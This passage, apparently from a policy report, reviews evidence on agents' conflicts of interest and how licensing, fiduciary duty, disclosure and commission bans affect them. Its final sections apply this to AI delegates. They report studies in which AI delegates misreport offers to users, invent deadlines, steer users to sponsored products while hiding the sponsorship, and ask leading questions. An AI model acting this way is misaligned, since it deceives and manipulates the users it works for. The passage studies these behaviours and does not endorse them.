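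Few researchers have found clear improvements from licensing. Larsen found some for teachers, mainly in richer areas. Farronato and colleagues classify most other studies as showing no effect or a harmful one, including Carroll and Gaston's 1981 work on electricians and dentists. Some of these classifications are debatable. Farronato and colleagues include a 1980 study of Californian contractors in this group, but the Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* calls its results mixed. *Appendix C* also calls the results mixed for a study of physicians that looked at deaths and malpractice suits.

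### Disloyalty that clients do not notice

Reviews and complaints are a reasonable guide to whether a plumber stopped a leak, but a much worse guide to an agent's loyalty, because clients can compare the result only with what they expected, not with what a loyal agent would have won. A seller whose buyer would have paid more sees only a quick sale at a plausible price and may leave a five-star review. An agent who pushes every client to settle early could even earn better reviews than a more patient one, because clients dislike waiting.

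Clients who do notice bad advice often take years. Honda (2025), in *Delayed Detection, Swift Blame*, measured the time between buying a financial product and complaining about the adviser in 53,950 American disputes from 2000 to 2022. The average was 46.6 months. About a tenth of clients complained within a year, and another tenth took eight years or more. Complaints came sooner when markets fell, which suggests that losses alert clients more than bad advice does. Not all the complaints were justified, and firms denied about 41% of them. But clients who never suspected anything are missing from the data, so a regulator that waits for complaints will act late on some breaches and never learn of others.

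The Massachusetts result therefore does not rule out that training made agents more loyal. Likewise, fewer complaints after stricter entry rules would not show that it did.

### Mortgage brokers and lawyers

Before the ban on paying mortgage brokers for higher rates, some states required brokers to post a bond or prove a minimum net worth. A bond puts money at risk if the broker cheats a borrower, much like the bonding costs that Jensen and Meckling described. Kleiner and Todd (2007), in *Mortgage Broker Regulations That Matter*, found that tighter requirements were associated with fewer brokers, who earned slightly more. They were also associated with fewer subprime loans, but a larger share of loans with high interest rates and more loans ending in foreclosure.

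Kleiner and Todd did not claim that the requirements caused all this, and states with worse lending may have tightened their rules in response. In a 2008 presentation, Kleiner reported no consistent effects from other broker regulations. He thought the results were consistent with licensing being mainly a barrier to entry that raises prices and reduces quality, but he left open that it could help curb abuses.

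Bonds and licences also could not have stopped the most obvious conflict of interest. Until 2011, federal rules let a lender pay a broker more for a more expensive loan, so a broker did not risk the bond or the licence just by accepting the payment. The threat of losing a licence can deter disloyal conduct only if a rule prohibits that conduct.

Most lawyers need a law degree and must pass a bar exam, which is far more than 70 hours of classes. Yet Watanabe's Florida estimates suggest that they put their own fees ahead of the client's share when deciding whether to continue a claim. Clients rarely complain to the bar about this, and a lawyer who gives convenient but defensible advice to settle has usually broken no clear rule.

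In July 2008 the U.S. Congress extended mortgage licensing with the Secure and Fair Enforcement for Mortgage Licensing Act (SAFE Act). The act bars people from arranging home loans without a state licence or a federal registration, and provides for background checks and a national registry. Only employees of banks, credit unions and similar institutions can use the federal registration, according to NCUA's *Secure and Fair Enforcement Mortgage Licensing Act (SAFE Act) Regulation G*. In 2014 the Mortgage Bankers Association asked for uniform testing of all loan officers, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *MBA Wants to Extend SAFE Act Loan Officer Testing to Banks* (2014).

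The registry should make it harder for a broker with a bad record to start again in another state. But it is hard to tell whether the Act made loans cheaper or brokers more honest, because the riskiest lending had already collapsed and the pay ban followed less than three years later. Comparing licensed brokers with registered bank employees would help only if their borrowers were similar.

### What misconduct costs a financial adviser

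Financial advisers provide the best evidence on how well the threat works, because their disciplinary records are public. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) tracks about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. All were registered with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers. The paper counts only six of FINRA's 23 kinds of disclosure as misconduct, including regulators' penalties, criminal cases and disputes that ended in a payment to the client. By this definition, 0.6% of advisers had a new case in a typical year, and about 7% had a record from some point in their career.

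| Position a year later | Advisers with new misconduct | Other advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Same firm | 52% | 81% |
| Another firm in the industry | 21% | 10% |
| Left the industry | 27% | 9% |

Firms therefore punish misconduct fairly often, but the industry as a whole is more lenient. Advisers who move after misconduct tend to join firms that pay less and employ more advisers with misconduct records. They are also more likely to offend again. An adviser with a new case had an 11% chance of another the following year, and the risk was still about 1.5% nine years later. Of all offenders, 27% had a second case, compared with about 2% if misconduct were random.

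Regulators seem to end few of these careers. FINRA suspended or barred about 700 advisers in 2015, but at a rate of 0.6%, nearly 4,000 advisers would have new misconduct cases each year. The comparison is rough because the two groups may not overlap, but most advisers who leave the industry after misconduct probably leave because a firm dismissed them and no other firm hired them.

A case on an adviser's record raises the chance of leaving the industry by about 18 percentage points. If the career is worth $200,000 more than the next-best job, the expected loss is $36,000, so the threat deters a breach worth $4,000 to the adviser only if more than one breach in nine ends up on the record. The deterrent is stronger if lost pay between jobs and lower pay afterwards are included, and weaker if the next-best job is nearly as good.

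In 2018 and 2019 FINRA proposed rules meant to push out high-risk brokers, and thousands left. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025), in *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors*, found that 98% of them are now registered with state regulators to sell insurance. Brokers who had committed misconduct under FINRA also had higher rates of misconduct in insurance afterwards. Losing one licence matters much less if another lets the same person sell financial products to the same kind of client. A sports agent who loses a union's certification has no such alternative within that league.

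Supervision matters too, even if the legal duties stay the same. In January 2012 the United States moved most advisory firms managing $25 million to $100 million from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, to state regulators, without changing the duties they owed clients. In *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019) found that complaints against these firms rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year compared with similar firms that stayed under the SEC, or 30% to 40% of the usual rate.

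Weaker supervision is the most convincing explanation for the rise in complaints, though better regulators might also have encouraged more people to complain. Complaints rose most in states whose regulators had the least money and staff, and against firms far from the regulator's office. They also rose more for advisers with past complaints and for firms with less sophisticated clients. The size of the effect is uncertain because the change also affected the SEC's workload.

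### An exam with more ethics in it

Entry exams may affect conduct as well as competence. In 2010 the exam for investment advisers shifted some of its coverage from rules and ethics to technical material. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared advisers at the same employer, in the same place and year, who had passed different versions. Those who had passed the version with more rules and ethics were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. They were also more likely to leave employers that had a scandal.

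The researchers think the exam taught advisers particular rules and also changed their view of acceptable behaviour. That is plausible, and the study is the best evidence that entry requirements can improve loyalty. But it measures only misconduct that came to light, which is just part of the problem. The Canadian advisers who sincerely recommended expensive funds would probably have passed either version of the exam and given the same advice.

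### Which function the evidence supports

The strongest evidence is that stricter licensing reduces competition and usually raises prices or incomes, while improvements in service are uncommon and hard to detect. Licences probably deter some disloyalty, but the results for financial advisers suggest that this depends on how closely a regulator watches and whether an offender can carry on elsewhere. A state that wants more loyal agents would therefore do better to spend money on inspections and shared disciplinary records than to require more hours of classes, though the content of exams may be worth changing. Inspectors would still need a clear rule to enforce, and the one lawmakers most often propose is a fiduciary duty to put the client first.

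## Do fiduciary duties and disclosure change how advisers behave?

Courts impose a fiduciary duty where one person trusts another to handle their affairs, as a client trusts a lawyer. The duty has four main parts. Suppose a home seller has told the agent to refuse anything below $310,000. Loyalty forbids the agent to take a secret payment from a buyer, or to represent that buyer as well without the seller's consent. Care requires the skill and effort of a reasonably competent agent. Obedience requires the agent to follow the seller's lawful instructions, so an agent who hints to buyers that $300,000 would do breaches this duty. Disclosure requires the agent to tell the seller what the seller would want to know, such as a buyer's remark that she could pay more.

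In most lawsuits people recover what they lost, but an agent who profits from disloyalty may have to hand over the profit even if the principal lost nothing. In the English case *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a family trust's solicitor used what he had learned in that role to buy shares in a company the trust partly owned. He improved the company, and both he and the trust gained, but the House of Lords made him give up his profit, less a payment for his work. The Texas Supreme Court took a similar view of lawyers' fees in *Burrow v. Arce* (1999), where clients complained about how their lawyers had settled claims over a chemical plant explosion. It held that a lawyer who commits a serious breach of duty can forfeit the fee even if the client proves no loss.

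That rule suits negotiation, because clients can rarely show what a loyal agent would have won. But it deters agents only if clients find out about the breach. An agent who secretly takes $4,000 and has a 10% chance of discovery expects to repay $400. If the court also cancels a $12,000 fee, the expected loss rises to $1,600, which is still less than the $4,000 taken. The breach remains profitable on average unless the chance of discovery is at least 25%.

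### Losses among agents who already owe the duty

Lawyers owe their clients all four duties, and in most American states a listing agent owes the seller loyalty under common law or statute. Some states let agents act as "transaction brokers", who help both sides and owe less to each. So the Florida lawyers who dropped claims too early were legally bound to put their clients first, and so were most of the real estate agents who got more for their own homes than for their clients' homes.

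The fiduciary duty did not prevent these losses, partly because it does little to address their cause. The duty of loyalty forbids conflicts that the client has not agreed to, but the client has agreed to the fee. A seller who signs a contract for a 6% commission has accepted an agent who keeps 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, whether or not the seller understands the incentive this creates. The agent also owes a duty of care, but can satisfy it with ordinary effort and a defensible recommendation. The losses might still have been larger without the fiduciary duty, and testing this requires comparing similar agents who do and do not owe it.

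### Brokers with and without the duty

Researchers can study the effect of fiduciary duties by comparing financial advisers in the United States. Registered investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty under federal law, while brokers, who sell many of the same products for commissions, have traditionally owed one only in some states.

Savers probably need protection from self-interested advice. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors posing as ordinary savers on nearly 300 visits to advisers in the Boston area. Each auditor brought a prepared portfolio. Some had chased funds with high recent returns, a mistake that benefits advisers by generating sales. Others held low-fee index funds, which textbooks recommend but which earn advisers little. The advisers tended to encourage return-chasing and pushed actively managed funds with higher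 fees, even on auditors who arrived with a low-fee, well-diversified portfolio.

The researchers designed the portfolios, so they knew which savers needed correcting. Nobody can know that from ordinary account records. But an audit cannot reveal motives, and advisers who sincerely believed in expensive funds, as the Canadian advisers did, would have given much the same advice. The auditors also didn't buy anything, so the study covers only what advisers tell prospective clients.

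*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) provides the cleanest evidence on the effects of the duty. It studies individual sales of deferred annuities, contracts in which a saver pays an insurer now in exchange for income later. It compares brokers in states whose courts impose the duty on them with brokers across the border in states whose courts do not, and uses investment advisers, who owe the duty everywhere, to check for other differences between the states. The duty raised the risk-adjusted return on the annuities sold by 0.25 percentage points a year and reduced the number of affected firms entering the market by 16%.

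On a $100,000 annuity, 0.25 percentage points is worth $250 a year. That is a meaningful gain for someone who holds the contract for decades, but it is much smaller than the 3.2% a year by which the Canadian advisers' clients trailed the market.

The fall in the number of firms could be good or bad, depending on why it happened. Suppose a firm can earn $60,000 a year from good advice or $100,000 from bad advice. If the duty only adds $70,000 of paperwork and insurance, firms giving good advice close while those giving bad advice stay open, so the average advice gets worse. If the duty instead exposes bad advice to an expected $50,000 in legal claims, bad advice earns only $50,000 and good advice pays better. Bhattacharya and colleagues found both effects in their data. In their simulations, advice kept improving as the duty became stricter, so the second effect seems to outweigh the first.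 In an earlier draft, they also reported that the duty did not reduce the volume of annuities sold, which is some evidence that savers could still find a broker.

Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied how a broader change affected sales of variable annuities, whose value depends on underlying investment funds. Insurers typically pay brokers more for selling the more expensive annuities, and sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. In 2016 the US Department of Labor moved to make these brokers fiduciaries when they advised on retirement savings. Sales of high-expense annuities then fell by 52%, insurers shifted their range towards cheaper products, and buyers ended up with lower costs.

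The fall is strikingly large given that most of the rule never took full effect. Firms seem to have changed what they sold because they expected to be liable. The fall is weaker evidence than the comparison across state borders, though, because the rule applied nationwide and other things may have changed at the same time. For example, the publicity alone may have made savers more suspicious of expensive annuities.

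### The Labor Department's rule in court

The department's authority comes from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs workplace pensions. Since 1975 the department has used a five-part test to decide who counts as a fiduciary adviser, and an adviser must meet every part. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed*, the adviser must give investment advice regularly, tailor it to the saver's needs, and give it under a mutual agreement that it will be the primary basis for the saver's decisions.

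The requirement of regular advice excludes many of the largest decisions. A worker who retires with $500,000 in a 401(k), the usual American workplace savings plan, may move it all into an individual retirement account (IRA) on the advice of someone they have just met. If that adviser never advises the worker again, the test is not met, even if the adviser earns a large commission.

The 2016 rule replaced the test with a much wider definition. Brokers could still earn commissions from IRA owners, but generally only if they signed a contract promising to act in the client's best interest. Clients could enforce that contract in court, individually or through class actions. The US Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups sued, and in 2018 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck the rule down, holding that the department had exceeded its authority (401(k) Specialist, *DOL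 Lets Biden-Era Fiduciary Rule Die in Court*). The judges reasoned that a fiduciary has a relationship of trust and confidence with the client, which a salesperson usually lacks.

In 2020 the department tried to reach the same advisers by reinterpreting the old test. It argued that a first recommendation to move a pension could count as regular advice if the adviser expected to keep advising the client. Two courts rejected that reading, according to Groom Law Group (2026). In 2024 the department issued a narrower rule aimed at one-time recommendations, such as moving a 401(k) into an IRA or buying an annuity. Insurance groups sued again, and in July 2024 two federal judges in Texas put the rule on hold.

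The department appealed, but the new administration asked the Fifth Circuit to dismiss the appeal, and the court did so in November 2025 (Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Labor Department's 401(k) Rule Case* (2025)). The Texas judges permanently struck down the rule on 12 and 17 March 2026, and the next day the US Department of Labor (2026) restored the 1975 test. Its regulatory agenda had listed a new rule for May 2026, but the department now had "no current plans" to write one. Lisa Gomez, who had run the responsible agency when the 2024 rule appeared, told ThinkAdvisor (2026) she was disappointed that people might never learn whether the revised version met the court's objections.

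In November 2026, the Department of Labor proposed to stop pension plan managers from using environmental or social aims to choose between funds (Almazora, 2026, *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries*). The proposal concerns which funds managers may pick, so an adviser who recommends a one-off transfer still has no fiduciary duty under ERISA.

Some rules still apply to such an adviser. InvestmentNews' *Texas court tosses Biden-era DOL fiduciary rule, handing win to industry groups* (2026) notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest and state standards remain in force. Since 2020 the regulation has forbidden brokers to put their own interests ahead of a retail customer's, and all 50 states have adopted standards for annuity sales. But Regulation Best Interest gives customers no new right to sue, so its effect depends on regulators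 enforcing it.

### What disclosure does

Brokers would rather disclose a conflict of interest than give it up, and lawmakers often agree. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, observe that almost every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. The argument for disclosure is that a client who knows the adviser earns more from one product can discount the adviser's praise of it.

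In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) used jars of coins to test how disclosing a conflict of interest affects advice. Estimators guessed how much money a jar held after a brief look from a distance. Each estimator had an adviser, who examined the jar closely and sent a suggested figure. All estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, while others earned more when their estimator guessed high. Some estimators with conflicted advisers were told of the conflict and others were not.

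| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average figure the adviser suggested | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess by the estimator | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical. They guessed $3.35 below the advice when they did not know about the conflict and $6.02 below it when they did. But the advisers had raised their figures by $4.00, which was more than the extra $2.67 the estimators took off, so the estimators who were told about the conflict made worse guesses.

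Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect clients to discount it. They may also feel less obliged to be fair once they have disclosed the conflict, because the client has been warned. In Crawford and Sobel's model of strategic advice, the receiver knows how biased the sender is and corrects for it exactly. The estimators knew only the direction of the bias, so they corrected too little.

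Cain, Loewenstein and Moore returned to the problem with four more studies in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). They found support for both explanations and confirmed that disclosure backfires when clients do not discount the advice enough. Clients discounted better when they saw biased and unbiased advice side by side, so disclosing a conflict may help them more if the disclosure includes an independent quote.

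Clients may still follow an adviser's recommendation after learning that the adviser has a conflict of interest. In six experiments, *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it. When a client knows that the adviser earns a bonus from one option, choosing another denies the adviser the money or implies that the adviser is dishonest. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, or when clients could decide in private or change their minds later. A home seller whose agent discloses a commission in person has none of these protections.

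In some of Sah's later studies, however, she notes that advisers gave less biased advice when they had to disclose, and she repeated the original experiment to investigate the contradiction. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and professional norms might make disclosure work better outside the laboratory. But they argue that experiments in which disclosure helped tend to make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying, whereas real advisers rarely lie outright. They favour one reasonable option over another, and often believe what they say.

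Reputation might also keep advisers honest. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This conclusion should hold best where clients eventually learn how good the advice was, as they can when the coins in a jar are counted. A plaintiff who settles never learns what the jury would have awarded.

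Most of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments with small payments between strangers, so it shows how disclosure can fail more reliably than how often it does. Outside the laboratory, written notices seem to have helped home buyers but confused mortgage borrowers.

### Bans on commissions

The United Kingdom and the Netherlands banned some commissions, removing payments that a fiduciary duty would only require advisers to ignore. From the end of 2012, British advisers could no longer accept commission from product companies for recommending new retail investments, and had to agree a fee with the client instead. The Dutch ban began in January 2013 with products such as mortgages, pensions and life insurance, and covered investment services a year later.

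Britain's ban on adviser commissions seems to have had its intended effect on products. A 2014 review for the regulator by the consultancy Europe Economics found that product charges had fallen by at least the amount of the old commissions, and that sales had moved away from products that used to pay advisers well. Some clients, however, were paying more for advice.

People with small savings bore most of the cost, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose advice takes eight hours of an adviser's time at £150 an hour, or £1,200:

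| Amount invested | 3% commission | £1,200 fee as a share of the investment |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £300 | 12% |
| £40,000 | £1,200 | 3% |
| £150,000 | £4,500 | 0.8% |

Under commissions, a client with £150,000 paid far more than the advice cost to provide, and an adviser could afford to see a client with £10,000 in the hope of a bigger sale later. Paying openly gave wealthier clients a reason to bargain and those with little to invest a reason to stay away. The British bank Lloyds stopped offering face-to-face investment advice to customers with less than £100,000 to invest. The Financial Advice Market Review, a 2016 inquiry by the government and regulators, found that the share of advice firms requiring a portfolio of more than £100,000 had risen from 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. By then savers were buying about two-thirds of retail investment products without advice, up from about 40%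 before the commission ban.

The ban was not the only cause. Britain also raised the qualifications advisers needed at the same time, which drove some out, and cheap online investment platforms were already growing. In the Netherlands, too, banks began reserving personal advice for larger accounts and moved other customers to managed portfolios or online services where they chose their own investments.

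Whether the people who lost advice were worse off depends on what they did next. Those who bought a cheap index fund online probably did better than the savers whom the Boston advisers steered into expensive funds, while those who left the money in a bank account for twenty years probably did worse. Boehm modelled a ban in a market for annuities and found that the gains and losses roughly balanced. Retirees no longer received distorted advice, but they had to choose without any. Annuities also became more expensive, because the people who still bought them were more likely to expect a long life, and such buyers cost insurers the most.

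Opponents of the American rules made a similar argument about a fiduciary duty. AltsWire reports that they cited a 2017 Deloitte study, commissioned by the securities industry's trade body, which counted more than 10 million small retirement accounts affected by the 2016 rule. The study relied on what firms said they had done. The annuity data suggest a milder effect, with fewer firms but no fewer sales. A duty probably reduces small savers' access to advice less than a commission ban does, because commissions can still pay for the advice, but for the same reason it removes less of the conflict of interest.

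### When a duty is enforceable

Fiduciary duty is at its most effective in American workplace pensions. Employees of the power company Edison International sued the managers of their 401(k) plan for offering retail versions of several mutual funds when the plan could have bought the same funds more cheaply. In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the managers had a continuing duty to monitor the plan's investments, and the employees eventually won. Anyone could see the breach by comparing the prices of the two versions. The plan had thousands of members, so the stakes were large, and each member could sue under ERISA.

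A home seller who accepts a low offer has none of these advantages. Nothing in the file shows whether the agent's advice was loyal or impatient, and a loss of $2,000 to $4,000 is too small to cover a lawyer's fees. Sellers also can't easily sue as a group, because each would have to show what their own house would have fetched. American home sellers did win a huge verdict against the industry, but they sued over commission rules that were the same for everyone, and they relied on competition law rather than their agents' duty of loyalty.

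The right to sue may explain why the 2016 rule affected the annuity market so much before it was fully in force. Brokers faced contracts that their clients could enforce, including through class actions. Regulation Best Interest sets a similar standard but leaves enforcement to regulators, who have to find the breaches themselves. Complaints rose against advisory firms that moved to state supervision, which suggests that the quality of oversight matters.

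## Which conflicts of interest carry over to AI delegates?

Human agents cost their clients money because extra work was a burden to them, because someone else paid them, or because they knew things the client did not. An AI delegate doesn't get tired and has no use for a commission, but its provider has costs and income. The provider also chooses the model, writes its standing instructions and decides which options the delegate can find. Most of the conflicts therefore carry over, with the provider in place of the human agent.

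### The cost of one more round

Software makes another round of bargaining very cheap. If a round uses 5 cents of computing and the provider keeps 1.5% of each extra dollar, then under the stopping rule the provider gains from any round expected to add more than $3.33. A listing agent with the same share needed $13,333 to justify another week. Settling too early should therefore matter much less for a house or a car than with a human agent, although $3.33 is still a lot on a $20 purchase. A provider that charges only a flat subscription gets no share of the gain, so it saves money by cutting every negotiation short.

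The company running an AI delegate can also save money by using a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests users might not notice. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude ask them what they wanted to buy and sell. For a week, AI delegates bargained with each other over more than 500 items without consulting the employees. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

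Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which the deals did not count. In two of the four runs, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of Opus 4.5, then its strongest. For the same item, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more than Haiku and saved buyers $2.45. The average price was about $20, so the better model gained either side roughly an eighth of the price. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

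The employees rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals negotiated by Opus averaged 4.05 and those by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

Project Deal shows a difference in skill that went unnoticed, but not disloyalty, because nobody gave either model a reason to favour anyone but its user. The participants were also volunteers trading cheap goods with colleagues. Still, a provider that quietly moved its users to a weaker model would save money and probably hear few complaints. Users could not easily compensate for a weaker model with instructions. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got higher prices, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking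 prices.

### Does supervision help?

A client who calls every week may get more work out of a human agent. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, looked for a similar effect in 11,200 negotiations between AI models. In some, the delegate could consult a user, played by another AI model, who had to approve the deal. In others, it had only a written description of what the user wanted.

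Delegates with a user won 13.7% more on average than those without one. The gain vanished when the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", and about half of it remained when the user took part only in the opening conversation. Supervision seems to have helped because of what users told their delegates. Human agents may also work harder simply because someone is watching, but these delegates showed no sign of that.

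Being able to talk to a user also led some delegates to mislead or pressure that user. They did so in 14.3% of games. One reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Another threatened to close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. A real estate agent who calls a barely adequate offer extraordinary stands to earn a commission, but these delegates had nothing to gain, and their misconduct was unrelated to how well they did. Users can therefore get bad advice from a delegate with no conflict of interest. The 14.3% is approximate because Pan and colleagues used an AI model to identify the misconduct.

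### Sponsors and commissions

Researchers have mostly studied conflicts of interest in AI by telling a model that some sellers pay its provider. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions, asked the model to favour airlines that paid the company a commission but did not require it to. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model could offer a cheap flight or a sponsor's flight at nearly twice the price. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so airlines' reputations could not explain the results.

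Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. All of these models now have successors, so the exact rates may be out of date. Models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to users who seemed poor (49%).

Human brokers tend to respond to the size of the payment. Wu and colleagues set the commission at 1%, 10% or 20% and found that most models responded more consistently to the user's finances than to the commission rate. This could be partly because many models already recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly make them do so more. But it also suggests that the models were mainly following the instruction, regardless of how much the company stood to earn. A lender had to pay thousands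 of brokers for each expensive loan they sold, while a provider may need only one sentence in a system prompt to influence its model's recommendations.

An instruction could also make a delegate more loyal, though not reliably. When Wu and colleagues told models to serve only the customer or only the company, most moved towards that side. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsor more than 90% of the time even when told to serve only the customer.

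In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight with a non-sponsor airline. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsor's flight anyway. When they did, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, although Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices or flight times.

People often choose what such assistants promote. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 people choose e-books, a randomly selected fifth of which were sponsored. Those who shopped through an AI model chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time, and most did not notice the steering. The rate was 22.4% for those who used an ordinary search page. Models instructed to persuade praised sponsored books lavishly and attached warnings to the others, but rarely made false claims. Without those instructions, the models described both kinds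 of book similarly.

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes a way for travel companies to measure steering in their own assistants. A simulated traveller considers the same trip twice, once after a message from an AI model that knows about the commission and once after a plain list of facts. In 143 borderline cases, the AI model's message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points for one simulated traveller and 3.5 points for another. The effect on ordinary bookings would probably be smaller, since most travellers are not so close to changing their minds.

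*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats Wu and colleagues' experiments on twelve models and finds that a user's short request for a table removes the tilt towards sponsors in all of them, except when the sponsored products harm the user, as predatory loans do. This defence works only for users who think to ask, and they must do so in their original instructions if the delegate buys without checking back.

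### The provider's own products

A provider can also have a financial interest without a sponsor, because it sells its own products. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* tested two coding assistants, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on building software that had to call an AI model. Claude Code chose Anthropic's service more than 80% of the time, and Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time.

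The researchers then told each assistant that the rival's service was faster and better documented. Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic 88% of the time. The same Claude model, given the same task without the Claude Code software, chose Anthropic 16% of the time. Claude Code comes with a description of how to use Anthropic's service, and the model seems to have treated it as a reason to prefer that service. This may be an innocent side effect of bundling a manual with the product, but it means that a test of the model alone could miss a heavy bias in the product.

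Some assistants have much less of a conflict. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) observes that a general assistant comparing several brands may have no reason to favour one merchant's income, and recommends that merchants who want a salesperson build a separate, clearly labelled one. This would separate the buyer's adviser from the seller's agent, as long as the general assistant's provider does not start taking money from merchants.

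### One provider on both sides

In Project Deal, Claude represented both the buyer and the seller in every deal, an arrangement called dual agency when one human agent does it. A provider that charged a fee per deal would, like a human dual agent, want a sale at almost any price. But software can keep the two sides apart better than a brokerage can, because copies of a model need not share memory, while colleagues can always talk to each other.

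A provider that serves both sides could instead profit from competition between them, so it has reason to sell each side an advantage that the other can cancel out. On Anthropic's figures, a seller who upgrades from Haiku to Opus gains $2.68 an item, and a buyer who upgrades gains $2.45. If both upgrade, the price should rise by only about 23 cents, yet both would be paying for the better model. They would still get some benefit from upgrading, because people with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

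An AI delegate can also inadvertently reveal its user's confidential information. Alavi and Nozari (2026) explain in *When Agents Shop for You* that a seller can infer what buyers would pay from how their delegates describe them, even if the delegates never mention a figure. For example, a delegate that looks for a pushchair "for a surgeon's first child" suggests to the seller that the buyer can afford a high price.

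### Amazon's shopping assistant

Amazon's shopping assistant combines several of these conflicts. Alexa for Shopping, launched in May 2026, searches for products, compares them and can buy them for the customer. Amazon also runs the store, sells some of the goods itself and charges other sellers to advertise. An Amazon vice president told customers that the assistant "goes to work on your behalf" (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now*), while Amazon Ads tells advertisers that they can join the assistant's conversations through sponsored prompts. According to Search Engine Land, Amazon says these prompts raise sales conversions by 6%.

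*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), points out that Amazon doesn't tell users how its assistant weighs Amazon's products against others, and that users don't know whether its recommendations put their interests ahead of Amazon's profit margins and advertisers. The brief argues that Amazon has an incentive to steer users, but it does not measure any steering. *Amazon, Walmart shopping chatbots accused of suppressing ‘Made in USA’ products* (Sunil, 2026) reports that US senators asked the Federal Trade Commission in September 2026 to investigate an unproven allegation that the two companies' chatbots suppress American-made products.

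Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2026 that American customers who use the Alexa for Shopping assistant spend 50% more per order than those who don't (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*). People who already placed large orders may be more likely to use it. To find out whether the assistant makes people spend more, Amazon would have to offer it to some customers at random and compare their orders with everyone else's.

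An outside delegate could give shoppers a second opinion. But in September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from shopping in its store, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Those concerns may be genuine. Muse would also not necessarily be more loyal to shoppers, since Meta earns most of its money from advertising. The block still makes it harder for customers to check Amazon's assistant against one with different interests.

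### Options the user never sees

A home seller at least hears about the offers that the agent advises against, but someone who sends an AI delegate to buy a suitcase may see only the suitcase it chose. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that users may never learn which options the delegate rejected or why, which also weakens disclosure, because a warning about sponsors is little use to someone who has nothing to compare. The problem is growing as delegates have less space to show options. In November 2026 Amazon began letting some customers shop by text message, and Rijo points out that a text has room for only a few products. Amazon has not said whether advertising will influence which ones appear.

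A delegate can also steer the outcome through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this on 40 simulated shopping tasks. The AI model picked the sponsored product in 40% of cases after a neutral question about the shopper's needs, and in 70% after a question designed to favour the sponsor. The targeted question left the shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. Every product stayed within budget, and a real shopper reading the conversation would see a sensible question and a suitable product. The study is small and had no human participants, so it shows that such steering is possible but not how common it is.

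### Stanford's test of loyal agents

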